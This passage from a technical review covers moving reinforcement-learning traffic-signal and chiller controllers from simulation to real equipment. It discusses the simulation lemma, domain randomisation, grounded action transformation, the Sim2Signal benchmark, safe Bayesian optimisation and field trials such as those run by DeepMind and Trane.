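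Safety researchers often count near misses, or conflicts, because crashes are rare even on real roads. *HERMES* (2026) states the premise that conflicts and crashes have related causes and that conflicts are much more frequent. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present path and speed. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Researchers call such measures surrogates because they stand in for crash counts.

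Several simulation studies assess safety by counting traffic conflicts. *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024) ran its driving controllers at 100 randomly chosen simulated intersections in three cities and analysed the trajectories with the US Federal Highway Administration's conflict-detection software. Mirbakhsh and Azizi counted a conflict when time-to-collision fell below 3 seconds, while Al Rafi and colleagues used 1.5 seconds. If a car travelling at 14 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 4 metres per second, time-to-collision is 2 seconds, which Mirbakhsh and Azizi would count as a conflict but Al Rafi and colleagues would not. Conflict counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

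The more serious objection is that researchers developed these measures for real trajectories. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) calls their use in traffic simulation questionable, since simulated cars avoid any interaction that could lead to a crash. It attributes the crashes that the US software detects to graphical inaccuracies in the simulators. Calibration may not help, since according to *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023), a model adjusted to match travel times and speeds can still produce too many or too few dangerous moments. A rise in simulated conflicts is still a good reason to hold back a controller, but a fall is much weaker evidence of safety because the dangerous behaviour may be missing from the model.

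### How much a small error can cost

The simulation lemma puts a limit on how far a controller's performance can differ between a simulator and the real system. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It compares two Markov decision processes with the same states $s$, actions $a$ and discount factor $\gamma$, and with rewards between 0 and 1. For any controller $\pi$,

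$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted total of rewards on the street when the controller starts in state $s$, and $\hat V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same total in the simulator. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward for a single step. $\delta$ is the largest error in predicting the next state, measured as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and on the street. If the chance of a car arriving in the next second is 20% in the simulator and 21% on the street, and everything else matches, the distance is 0.01. Lobel and Parr use a measure twice as large, $\epsilon_T = 2\delta$, so their formula has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator.

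Kwesiga and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.99$. With rewards of at most 1, the highest possible total is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If the simulator's rewards are exactly right and its predictions are off by 1% per step, the lemma allows a difference of

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{(1-0.99)^2} = 99$$

Even with a 1% error, which would be excellent accuracy for a traffic model, a controller that scores a perfect 100 in the simulator could therefore score 1 on the street without contradicting the lemma.

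Part of the problem is the lemma's arithmetic, which adds a fresh 1% error at every step, even after the errors add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the chance that the simulator and the street are still in agreement, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. Their bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

and it gives 49.7 in the same example. No smaller bound can hold in general, because they construct a case that reaches it. In traffic terms, the simulated junction flows freely forever and earns 1 per step. The real one has a 1% chance per step of locking up, after which it earns 0 and never recovers.

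Real traffic jams eventually clear. If the jam in this example has a 10% chance of clearing at each step, in both the simulator and the street, the same calculation gives a loss of 8.3 instead of 49.7. The prediction error is still 1%, so most of the worst-case loss came from assuming that the junction never recovers. A town can use old traffic data to estimate its recovery time, which is much easier than measuring total variation distance.

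Actual losses may also be smaller because few controllers meet every situation. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the gap as a sum of one-step errors along the path that the controller follows in the real system. Even large errors in how a simulator models snow therefore add nothing to the gap in July.

The lemma also compares the same controller in the simulator and on the street. A town may instead want to know how far its controller falls short of the best one possible on its street. Even if training found the best controller for the simulator, Lobel and Parr show only that this shortfall is at most twice the bound. With the improved bound of 49.7, that limit is 99.4 out of 100, which is not a useful guarantee either.

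## Methods for narrowing the gap and how well they work

Theory gives few guarantees about how a controller trained in simulation will perform on the street, so engineers try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality before installing one. They can find out how the site differs from the simulation and correct for it, or train the controller on so many variations that the difference matters less. These methods vary greatly in what they require from the real junction.

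| Method | What engineers do | What they need from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Adjust the simulator until it matches measurements | Traffic counts, travel times or vehicle tracks |
| Domain randomisation | Vary the simulator's settings from one training run to the next | Only a plausible range for each setting |
| Grounded action transformation | Swap commands inside the simulator so that their results resemble the street's | Records of the controller running the real signals |
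| State prediction | Choose each command for the traffic it will meet when it takes effect | The length of the delay and the commands still waiting |
| Reconstruction | Estimate the true readings from faulty ones | A realistic description of the sensor faults |
| Meta-learning | Train a controller that can adapt quickly to a new junction | A few hours of retraining on live traffic |

### Calibration and domain randomisation

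Ordinary calibration picks one value for each simulator setting, although several combinations may fit the measurements equally well. If a real queue clears more slowly than the simulated one, drivers may be leaving longer gaps or accelerating more gently, and a count at the stop line cannot show which. Al Rafi and colleagues used a statistical form of calibration that keeps all the plausible combinations. From summary figures of how traffic moved, a neural network estimates the probability of each combination of five settings: following time, minimum gap, acceleration, braking and vehicle length. Each further hour of recorded traffic updates the estimate, and each training run draws its settings from the latest version.

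Domain randomisation also draws new settings for each run, but from ranges that engineers choose beforehand. Training looks for the controller $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim M}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\right]$$

where $\mu$ is one set of simulator settings and $M$ is the distribution they come from. The inner average is the controller's expected score in one version of the junction, and the outer average runs over all the versions. The winner on average may be second-best in every single version, including the one that happens to match the street.

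Müller and Sabatelli trained a controller for the Lemgo junction this way on 10,000 simulated hours. Each hour had different driving behaviour, between 85% and 118% of the measured traffic, and sensors that missed up to 6% of vehicles. They then tested it in VISSIM, a commercial simulator with a different driver model and a more accurate map of the junction. Compared with direct transfer, queues fell from 13.7 to 10.0 metres and the longest wait in each lane fell from 206 to 137 seconds on average, while pedestrian waits barely changed. How much of the gap remained is unknown, because VISSIM was too slow to train a controller in and so provide a best case for comparison.

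*Fully-Autonomous, Vision-based Traffic Signal Control* (Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis, 2022), an earlier study from Aston University, randomised the simulated camera images used to train its controller. The controller receives a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels and chooses a phase every few seconds. The simulator draws clear skies, night, rain and snow. Part of what Garg and colleagues call domain randomisation is further training, because the controller learns in one set of scenes and then continues learning in new ones. They report good transfer to CCTV images from real junctions. These images can be used to check whether the controller picks a sensible phase for the traffic in view, but the traffic in them doesn't respond to its choice. The study is therefore better evidence about recognising cars in bad weather than about controlling traffic.

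### Grounded action transformation on one junction

Calibration and domain randomisation both need a simulator with the right settings to adjust. Grounded action transformation, a method from robotics, changes the commands sent to the simulator and leaves the simulator itself unchanged.

In the earlier wet-road example, a 20-second green serves ten cars in the simulator but only eight on the street. With 15 cars waiting, five would remain in the simulator and seven on the street. Without a correction, the controller would learn the simulator's result. The correction has three steps:

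1. A *forward model*, which is a neural network trained on records from the street, takes the current traffic and the command and predicts what the street would look like next. For 15 cars and a 20-second green, it predicts seven cars.
2. An *inverse model*, trained on records from the simulator, takes two traffic states and finds the command that leads from one to the other there. To get from 15 cars to seven, the simulator needs a 16-second green.
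3. The simulator carries out the 16-second green, and the training program records the result as the effect of the 20-second green that the controller requested.

If $s$ is the traffic state, $a$ the requested command, $f$ the forward model and $h$ the inverse model, the command that the simulator carries out is

$$\hat a = h\big(s,\, f(s,a)\big)$$

The controller learns how traffic behaves on wet roads, even though the simulator models dry ones. Engineers then run the improved controller on the street, collect new records, retrain both models and repeat the process. They install neither model in the signal cabinet, so the controller's commands apply there unchanged.

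The match is never perfect. A 16-second green that stands in for a 20-second one gives the cross street four seconds less to fill up than it would have in reality. The mismatch is larger for controllers that choose a phase for a fixed interval, like those in the traffic papers on this method, because no phase in the simulator lets out exactly eight cars instead of ten. This may be one reason the gains have been modest.

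In *Sim2Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*, Da, Mei and colleagues trained a controller in CityFlow, a fast traffic simulator, then tested it in a second simulator, SUMO, which stood in for real streets and had more sluggish vehicles. The average trip took 111 seconds in CityFlow. With direct transfer, it took 159 seconds in SUMO, and 177 seconds when the vehicles also pulled away more slowly. Grounding cut these times to 149 and 163 seconds, closing about a fifth of the gap in each case.

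Inaccurate forward or inverse models can widen the gap, because they replace sensible commands with nearly random ones. Da and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty of each replacement and make it only when that uncertainty is below the average for that round of training. Otherwise the simulator carries out the original command.

Street records are the hardest part to obtain. A forward model predicts badly in conditions that its records do not cover, and a year of records may include only a few snowy rush hours. In *Prompt to Transfer*, Da, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 how weather changes driving and fed its estimates to the forward model. For a snowy road, GPT-4 gave an acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared and a start-up delay of 0.65 seconds. The snow setting in their test simulator used 0.5 for both. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates match real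 snow, because the researchers chose the test values themselves. At an acceleration of 0.5, a car needs 27 seconds to reach 48 km/h, which is slow even for a careful driver.

In a network of several junctions, traffic released by one signal queues at the next. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to handle this. A single pair of models for the whole network can represent every interaction, but 16 junctions with eight phases each have about 281 trillion joint commands, and no town could record more than a tiny fraction of them. Separate models for each junction are easy to train but leave out the effects of neighbouring junctions. The paper's own method also gives each junction's models the traffic and commands of nearby junctions. On a grid with a radius of one, each junction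 has at most four neighbours, so its models have to cover at most 32,768 joint commands.

This creates a new difficulty, because a junction's models assume that its neighbours carry out the commands they requested, but grounding replaces those commands too. Turnau and colleagues call this problem cascading invalidation and propose two remedies.

### Late commands and faulty readings

State prediction deals with delay by basing each request on the state predicted for when it takes effect. In the two-approach junction described earlier, each request takes effect after 40 seconds. At 40 seconds, 19 cars are waiting in the north and none in the west, so the simple rule requests green for the north. A predictive controller first accounts for the commands already on their way, all of them north greens. It predicts seven cars in the north and eight in the west at 80 seconds, when its request will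 take effect, so it requests green for the west. The west gets its green at 80 seconds, rather than at 120 under the simple rule.

Al Rafi and colleagues tested two ways of predicting the traffic after the countdown. Delayed-Q runs a learned traffic model through the waiting commands one at a time, and PRLight makes the prediction in a single step.

Reconstruction applies the same idea to sensors. Engineers take correct readings from the simulator, corrupt them, and train a network to recover the originals. The controller then trains on the repaired readings. Other methods, called latent methods, convert the readings into a compressed description that is meant to stay the same whether or not the sensors are faulty. Neither approach can recover information the sensors never sent. If a lane's detector is dead, the network can only guess that lane's queue from the other lanes.

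### Learning to adapt

In meta-learning, each version of the simulator becomes a practice exercise in adapting. Müller and Sabatelli used a widely used form called model-agnostic meta-learning. Starting from the network's weights $\theta$, the training program takes a small corrective step for version $i$ of the junction:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_i(\theta)$$

Here $L_i$ measures how badly the controller does in that version, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The program then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total of $L_i(\theta_i')$, the losses after correction. Domain randomisation trains weights that already do well in most versions, whereas meta-learning trains weights that a step or two can turn into a good controller for any one version.

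In the VISSIM test, the meta-learned controller beat domain randomisation even before it had adapted, with the longest wait per lane averaging 98 seconds compared with 137. Part of this improvement came from making pedestrians wait longer, an average of 4.9 seconds compared with 3.5 under direct transfer. Five simulated hours of adaptation then improved the score under two sets of sensor errors and worsened it under a third. Averaged over all three, the adapted controller scored slightly lower than the unadapted one, so adaptation, the step that distinguishes meta-learning, gave no overall benefit.

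Müller and Sabatelli suspect that the reward is the problem. During training the program has access to the true queues, but at the junction it has only the sensor readings, so a missed car can make a bad command look good. The method also learned nothing until they cut the runs from an hour to 30 minutes.

### The Sim2Signal benchmark

These studies used different junctions, faults and comparisons, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. The Sim2Signal benchmark, which Al Rafi and colleagues at Arizona State University published in September 2026, tested 18 methods with the same procedure. It has ten road networks from five places (Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou), with one to 16 signals each, and 33 settings that each create one kind of gap. The team applied the methods to two base controllers, DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the future reward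 of each phase, and PressLight, which learns to balance the queues before and after the junction. The 18 methods did not include meta-learning.

Each method started from the same trained controller and could use up to 300 more hours of traffic, including at most 100 from the "real" side. A town that tested only in the weekday afternoon rush hour would need 20 weeks to collect 100 hours.

The team trained the controllers in CityFlow and used SUMO to represent real streets. They first calibrated the two simulators against each other, but average travel times still differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds with no deliberate gap. At the single Cologne junction, the difference was 13 seconds on a 42-second trip. When the team added mild sensor errors there, DQN's gap was 13.7 seconds, nearly all of which had been present before. The finding that direct transfer loses performance under all four sources of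 gap is therefore true on average, but some of the individual losses come mostly from differences between the two simulators.

Delayed commands caused a larger performance loss than any other type of setting, but were the easiest to correct. Both methods that predict the later traffic state removed most of the loss, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the actual delay reached 60. A controller that trained with the delay but made no prediction recovered much less, which is good evidence that the improvement came from prediction. The delays of 20 to 60 seconds represent the effect of countdown displays, so a junction without one may hardly have this problem.

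**Phase rules.** For Tempe and Bullhead City, the team had real American signal plans, so it could test a controller trained without the rules on phase order. In three of the five settings, the rules forbade about 43% of phase changes. Domain randomisation and grounding both helped, and masking forbidden commands at run time helped further. A town can avoid most of this gap by putting its real rules into the simulator, as the Lemgo team did.

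For gaps in driving behaviour and weather, domain randomisation, statistical calibration and two of the three forms of grounding recovered about the same amount of lost performance, while the basic form of grounding recovered almost none. Domain randomisation looks like the better choice here because it needs no street data, whereas the others used 100 hours of it. But the test was severe, with rain that cut acceleration from 2.6 to 0.75 metres per second squared, so a car needed 18 seconds to reach full speed instead of five.

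The team also scored controllers on a hidden goal, such as lower emissions or fewer conflicts, and gave the methods only a total score after each hour on the real side. Only one method improved on direct transfer. It estimated the goal's hidden weights from these totals and retrained the controller. It also kept the original controller as an option, so by design it could not do worse than direct transfer. Two methods that searched for a better set of weights did worse than no correction.

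Setting these goals was difficult. The first fairness score compared how many vehicles from each road got through the junction, so a gridlocked junction scored well because every road was equally stuck. The team had to add a penalty for waiting.

The Sim2Signal benchmark does not include pedestrians, so it could not have shown that the meta-learned controller at Lemgo gained part of its advantage by making pedestrians wait.

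### Sensor faults, setting by setting

The benchmark's appendix gives travel times for every combination of network and fault. The table shows how often each method beat direct transfer across ten networks and four levels of each fault, with DQN as the base controller.

| Fault | Domain randomisation helped | Reconstruction helped | None of the six methods helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in the readings | 25 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
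| Short detection range | 28 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Dead detectors | 13 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

A count of gains doesn't show their size, which can be a tenth of a second or half an hour. At Bullhead City's single junction, direct transfer failed badly when the detection range was 100 metres. Only 81 vehicles finished their trips in the hour, compared with 1,373 under reconstruction. Less congested places had little room for improvement. At the single Ingolstadt junction, no method beat direct transfer at any level of random error.

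Dead detectors are the exception to the general pattern. They caused the smallest typical loss of any sensor fault, but corrections often made that loss larger. When each detector at the single Tempe junction had a 50% chance of failing, direct transfer added 12 seconds to the average trip, reconstruction added 125 and domain randomisation added 342.

On four of the five single junctions, direct transfer has exactly the same result at a 5% failure rate as at 20%. The most likely explanation is that the same detectors failed in both tests. If so, each of these figures describes only one particular set of failed detectors, and the methods might have ranked differently with another set.

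Every run in the benchmark used the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance events, and a single run can be very misleading. On Bullhead City's three-signal network, cutting the detection range to 50 metres added 1,951 seconds to DQN's average trip, but cutting it to 20 metres added only 260. A shorter range can hardly be better for traffic, so the difference probably depends on whether the network happened to lock up. On the city's single-junction network, moderately heavy random errors added 1,331 seconds under DQN and 17 under PressLight. After the best correction, the two controllers' gaps were much closer, within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases.

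The scoring also favoured the correction methods. The team averaged the scores of each method's five best checkpoints, which are versions of the controller saved at different points in training, but evaluated direct transfer only once. A town couldn't select controllers this way, because it would have to test dozens of versions on the public. Where a method did worse than direct transfer despite this advantage, the result is fairly convincing evidence that the method failed.

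None of the six methods makes a learned controller worth running when most of its detectors have failed. Fixed-time signals are a useful baseline because they don't use sensors. When each detector had a 5% chance of failing, the best DQN version beat fixed-time signals on all ten networks. At 70%, fixed-time signals beat every DQN version on nine of the ten.

### Why domain randomisation looked better before

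Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that methods which estimate what has changed usually recover more performance than methods which make the controller insensitive to change. The strongest support comes from the results on delay and random sensor errors. Domain randomisation, which aims for insensitivity, was still competitive on driving behaviour and, combined with masking, performed best on phase rules, so the conclusion counts against it in fewer cases than it first appears.

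The earlier studies also made an easier comparison, since a method can do much better than direct transfer without being the best available. Müller and Sabatelli found that domain randomisation outperformed direct transfer at one junction where direct transfer did badly, but it did worse than meta-learning when they compared those two methods.

Half of the random-error levels in Sim2Signal were harsher than anything in training, whereas Müller and Sabatelli drew their test errors from the same ranges as in training. The harsher tests do not seem to have put domain randomisation at an unfair disadvantage. In Sim2Signal's appendix, domain randomisation with DQN beat direct transfer in 17 of 20 cases at the two error levels beyond its training range, but in only eight of 20 at the two levels inside it.

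The better explanation is that Sim2Signal's domain randomisation trained the controller only for bad sensors. Every hour of training combined random errors, a shortened detection range and a 10 to 30% chance of failure for each detector, whereas Müller and Sabatelli's sensors missed at most 6% of vehicles. A controller trained for terrible sensors performs somewhat worse when the sensors are decent, so this training helps overall only where direct transfer would have failed badly. At Bullhead City's single junction, with moderately heavy random errors, randomisation cut the added travel time from 1,331 seconds to 17. At the single Ingolstadt junction, with mild errors, it raised the added travel time from 9 seconds to 78.

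A town can roughly tell which case it is in by running the uncorrected controller in a second simulator with its own sensors' known faults. If the loss is only a few seconds, domain randomisation can help little and may well make the controller perform worse.

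## Trial configurations and staged testing

A second simulator can expose weaknesses that a town already suspects, but some facts about a site appear only when a controller runs the real equipment. Each such run is a trial, and some will go badly. Learning depends on these trials, because a training program that has never tried a ten-second green light on a crowded road has no record of the result, and evolutionary training has to run its poor candidates too. A poor candidate wastes a few seconds of computing time in a simulator, but on a street or in a plant it can wear out machinery or put people at risk.

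### What a bad trial can damage

Frequent starts wear compressors and large pumps. A motor switched directly onto the mains draws roughly six times its running current for a few seconds, which heats the windings, and they then need time to cool. A controller that acts every five minutes could switch a chiller 288 times a day, and early in training it may switch often, because a score based on energy use barely reflects the wear. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which a rule let chillers turn on or off at most once every two hours, or 12 times a day.

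A valve can do its damage in one movement. When it suddenly stops flowing water, the pressure in the pipe rises by

$$\Delta p = \rho\, c\, \Delta v$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $c$ is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and $\Delta v$ is the drop in flow speed. In a stiff pipe $c$ is about 1,000 metres per second, so stopping water that moves at 1 metre per second adds about 10 bar to the few bar at which town mains normally run. The full surge occurs if the valve closes before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes two seconds in a pipe one kilometre long. A controller that tries this once gets no milder warning first.

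Cooling trials can also harm whatever the plant is cooling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that trial and error on a running data centre may overheat servers and shut them down.

Harm to people is hard to see in trial results. A candidate lighting controller that leaves half the lamps off may hurt nobody on most nights, so it looks harmless in the trial while earning an excellent energy score. At a junction, a candidate controller that keeps pedestrians waiting for three minutes will tempt some of them to cross on red. If the sensors register that they have gone, their waiting time drops to zero and the controller's reward improves.

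Trials also take time, which is partly why Nascimento and Lucena evolved their street lights in a simulator. Suppose a town evolves a street-light controller on real streets, testing 50 candidates in each of 100 generations for one night each. The search would take 5,000 nights, or almost 14 years. Testing on 50 streets at once would shorten it to 100 nights, but 50 neighbourhoods would then have a trial configuration every night, and a candidate tested on a quiet street could outscore a better one tested beside a railway station.

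### Learning from past logs

Most plants already store years of readings and commands, and a controller can learn from these logs without new trials. This approach is called offline reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues encountered a weakness in it during their cooling project. Their logs came from handwritten rules that always gave the same command in the same conditions, and many settings never changed. The neural networks learned to predict energy use from weather and load, without using the commands. They still predicted the logged energy use well, so the usual accuracy measure did not show the problem.

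Luo and colleagues tested their networks by changing one command at a time and watching how the prediction changed. At a cooling load of 200 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts), two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons they use less. A network that predicts the same energy use for one chiller as for two has not learned this relationship. The team assembled a few dozen such relationships and used a network's average result on them as the main test for releasing it. They eventually trained only on data from days when their own controller was in charge, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules.

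Logs can be more useful for building a simulator. The tropical data-centre study used measurements from a test facility to train models of air temperature and humidity, then trained its controller inside those models. It planned to connect the controller to the plant only after this training. The models still have to extrapolate to conditions that the logs do not contain.

### Limits on live trials

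Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit to the usual goal. Training looks for the controller $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $c_t$ is a cost such as seconds of pedestrian waiting beyond one minute, and $d$ is the most the operator accepts. A common way to solve this, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the reward with $r_t - \lambda c_t$. The training program raises the price $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost falls below. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes a real-world case that used this method.

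The method is better suited to a simulator than to live use on streets, for two reasons. The program finds the right penalty for breaking the limit by breaking it during training. The limit also applies to an average, so 99 good hours can make up for one terrible one.

Luo and colleagues filtered commands instead, because they found it very hard to get building operators to specify penalty values. Ten networks each predict what a command will do. The controller rejects the command if the average prediction plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ten predictions differ, breaks a limit. For example, if the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F, an average prediction of 44.2 °F passes with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F but fails with one of 1.0 °F. The filter is stricter when the predictions differ more, but it gives no protection when all ten networks make the same mistake.

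Rate limits require no prediction. If a valve may move by at most 5% of its travel per second, closing it takes 20 seconds, and the surge in the kilometre of pipe drops from 10 bar to roughly 1. But a rate limit doesn't restrict how far a setting can eventually move. A temperature setting that may change by half a degree every five minutes can still move six degrees in an hour, so engineers also need to keep trials within a fixed band around a setting they trust. In one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues controlled, chiller temperatures had to stay between 40 and 52 °F, and most of the candidate commands were close to the previous one. With small steps, however, the search may never reach a better setting that lies beyond a bad one.

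### One step of safe Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, so it needs few trials. Ordinary versions often pick settings far from the current one because those provide the most information, but this can crash the machine early on. A safer version, SafeOpt, tries only settings that are very likely to score above a minimum. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt to tune a small four-rotor aircraft, with no failures during the experiments.

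Suppose an operator wants to tune the temperature of the chilled water leaving a plant. Warmer water takes less energy to make but cools the rooms less. Each setting gets a score that combines energy use and comfort, and a score below 45 is unacceptable. So far the operator has tried 6 °C, which scored 54, and 7 °C, which scored 60.

A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts untried settings from nearby tried ones, gives each setting an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. SafeOpt uses the range from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu + 2\sigma$. The figures below assume that scores vary by about 10 points around 55, measurements are off by about 1 point, and the correlation between two settings $d$ degrees apart is $e^{-d^2/8}$.

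| Setting | Estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 54.2 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| 7 °C | 59.8 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| 8 °C | 63.1 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| 9 °C | 62.6 | 49.1 | 76.2 |
| 10 °C | 59.9 | 42.0 | 77.9 |
| 11 °C | 57.3 | 37.8 | 76.9 |

One step then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm lists the settings whose lower limit is at least 45. These are 6, 7, 8 and 9 °C, the *safe set*.
2. Within the safe set, it looks for *maximisers*, settings that could turn out to be the best. The highest lower limit is 57.8, at 7 °C. The upper limit for 6 °C is only 56.2, so that setting drops out and 7, 8 and 9 °C remain.
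3. It also looks for *expanders*, safe settings where a very good result would make another setting safe. A high score at 8 or 9 °C would do this for 10 °C.
4. Among maximisers and expanders, it tries the setting with the widest range. This is 9 °C, whose range spans 27 points.

If 9 °C scores 64, the lower limit for 10 °C rises from 42.0 to 54.2 and that setting joins the safe set. The lower limit for 11 °C rises to 44.5, which is still half a point too low for it to be included.

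The multiplier of 2 in front of $\sigma$ is the weak part. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) points out that SafeOpt's guarantee needs a multiplier derived from theory, but practical versions usually use 2 or another constant, so the guarantee no longer holds. The paper's simulations show that the true score can leave the range even in fairly easy cases. A valid multiplier depends on a mathematical measure of how irregular the true score is, and engineers currently have no reliable way to bound that measure.

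Fiedler and colleagues propose a version that needs only a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error. If the score cannot change by more than 8 points per degree and the measurement is off by at most 1 point, then a measured score of 64 at 9 °C guarantees a score of at least $64 - 1 - 8 \times 2 = 47$ at 11 °C. With a maximum slope of 10, the guaranteed score is only 43 and the setting stays off limits. Engineers can often estimate a slope from physics. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reports the first use of this version on a safety-critical problem outside simulation.

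Neither version suits a junction very well. Traffic can get worse gradually as a green phase gets shorter, then collapse once a queue blocks the next junction. An accurate maximum slope would have to be steep enough to cover that collapse, and the algorithm would then make only very small changes.

### The DeepMind and Trane trials

Google DeepMind and the building-services company Trane Technologies let a learning controller run the chillers at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues report that each trial lasted three months, and the published charts for one of them run from July to November 2021. The controller learned from the buildings themselves, without a simulator, and the team retrained it every day.

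Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 commands that satisfied 59 fixed rules. Its networks predicted the energy use of each combination and checked 24 limits on measured quantities such as water temperature. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it ran a trial in which uncertainty counted in a combination's favour, so it tended to test promising commands it knew little about. The limits also applied to trials.

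The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller reduced energy use by 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use complex, and stayed within the measured limits about as often as Trane's rules did. Some limits were so tight that Trane's rules did not meet them either. Sometimes the 59 rules restricting the learned controller's commands contradicted each other and left no permitted command, so the plant went back to Trane's rules until a person returned control to the learned controller.

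These trials were careful, and they are better evidence than the 40% cut in cooling energy at Google's data centres announced in 2016. Critics faulted that result for lacking peer review, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Trane had also improved its own rules before the trials, which made them harder to beat. But the savings were largest in cool weather with low loads, and both trials fell in the milder part of the year, so a full summer would probably have lowered the percentage saved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the results as two live field experiments, not a broad, durable rollout.

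### Newer trials and the case for live learning

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods of controlling a heat pump, each run for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The reinforcement learning controller started from past logs and kept learning in the house. Model predictive control repeatedly plans ahead using an explicit model of the building. Compared with a constant temperature setting, the reinforcement learning controller saved 20.9% of heating energy and model predictive control saved 18.1%.

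The uncertainty ranges, 2.6 to 38.3% and 4.4 to 30.9%, are far too wide to tell which was better. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller, once soon after it started and twice around the middle of the month. The controller also kept the house cooler, so some of its saving may simply have come from less heating.

Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of earlier home trials in the literature, 30 of them from one 2025 study in a Swiss demonstration building. That study reported that a controller first trained in a simulator saved 26 to 32% without loss of comfort. For larger plants, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 trial by Zhan and colleagues in which a controller trained on logs saved 14 to 21% in a working data centre.

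The argument for learning on real equipment is that a simulator contains only what its builders knew about. In the DeepMind and Trane trials, one chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe. The controller learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to get water at the permitted 45. A simulator built from the plant's drawings would not have included this mismatch. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) adds that simplified assumptions about occupancy and load tend to inflate simulated results. Mulayim and colleagues count the work of making a detailed simulator for every building as a separate obstacle.

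These are good arguments for cooling, where a bad trial usually ends with a complaint and the old controller can take over within minutes. At a junction, a bad trial could kill a pedestrian who steps out, so it makes more sense for signal controllers to learn in simulation and be tested on the real equipment. Even Luo and colleagues plan to use simulators, partly to check a new version before installing it in a building.

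### From software to the street

Testing can replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages.

| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The signal computer's program, run on an ordinary computer | Commands that break timing or phase-order rules | Lost messages, slow hardware, bad wiring |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The signal computer or plant controller itself | Late, refused or dropped commands | Errors in the simulated traffic or plant; dirty or broken field sensors |
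| Scaled physical model | Small vehicles, cameras and signals | Missed vehicles, effects of camera position | Human behaviour, weather, full-size vehicles |
| Shadow mode | The site and its sensors | Bad input data, strange commands | What the commands would have caused |
| Limited release | Everything, at one site or for certain hours | How people and equipment respond | Rare events, other seasons, other sites |

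The first stage tests a learned controller only if the controller's commands pass through the signal program. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025) connected MaxTime, a program used in real signal cabinets, to a simulated corridor of seven junctions. MaxTime ran the existing actuated timings for comparison, and the learned controller cut travel times by 2% in the main direction and 24% in the secondary one. But the learned controller sent its commands to the simulator through separate code, so the test could not show whether MaxTime would have accepted them.

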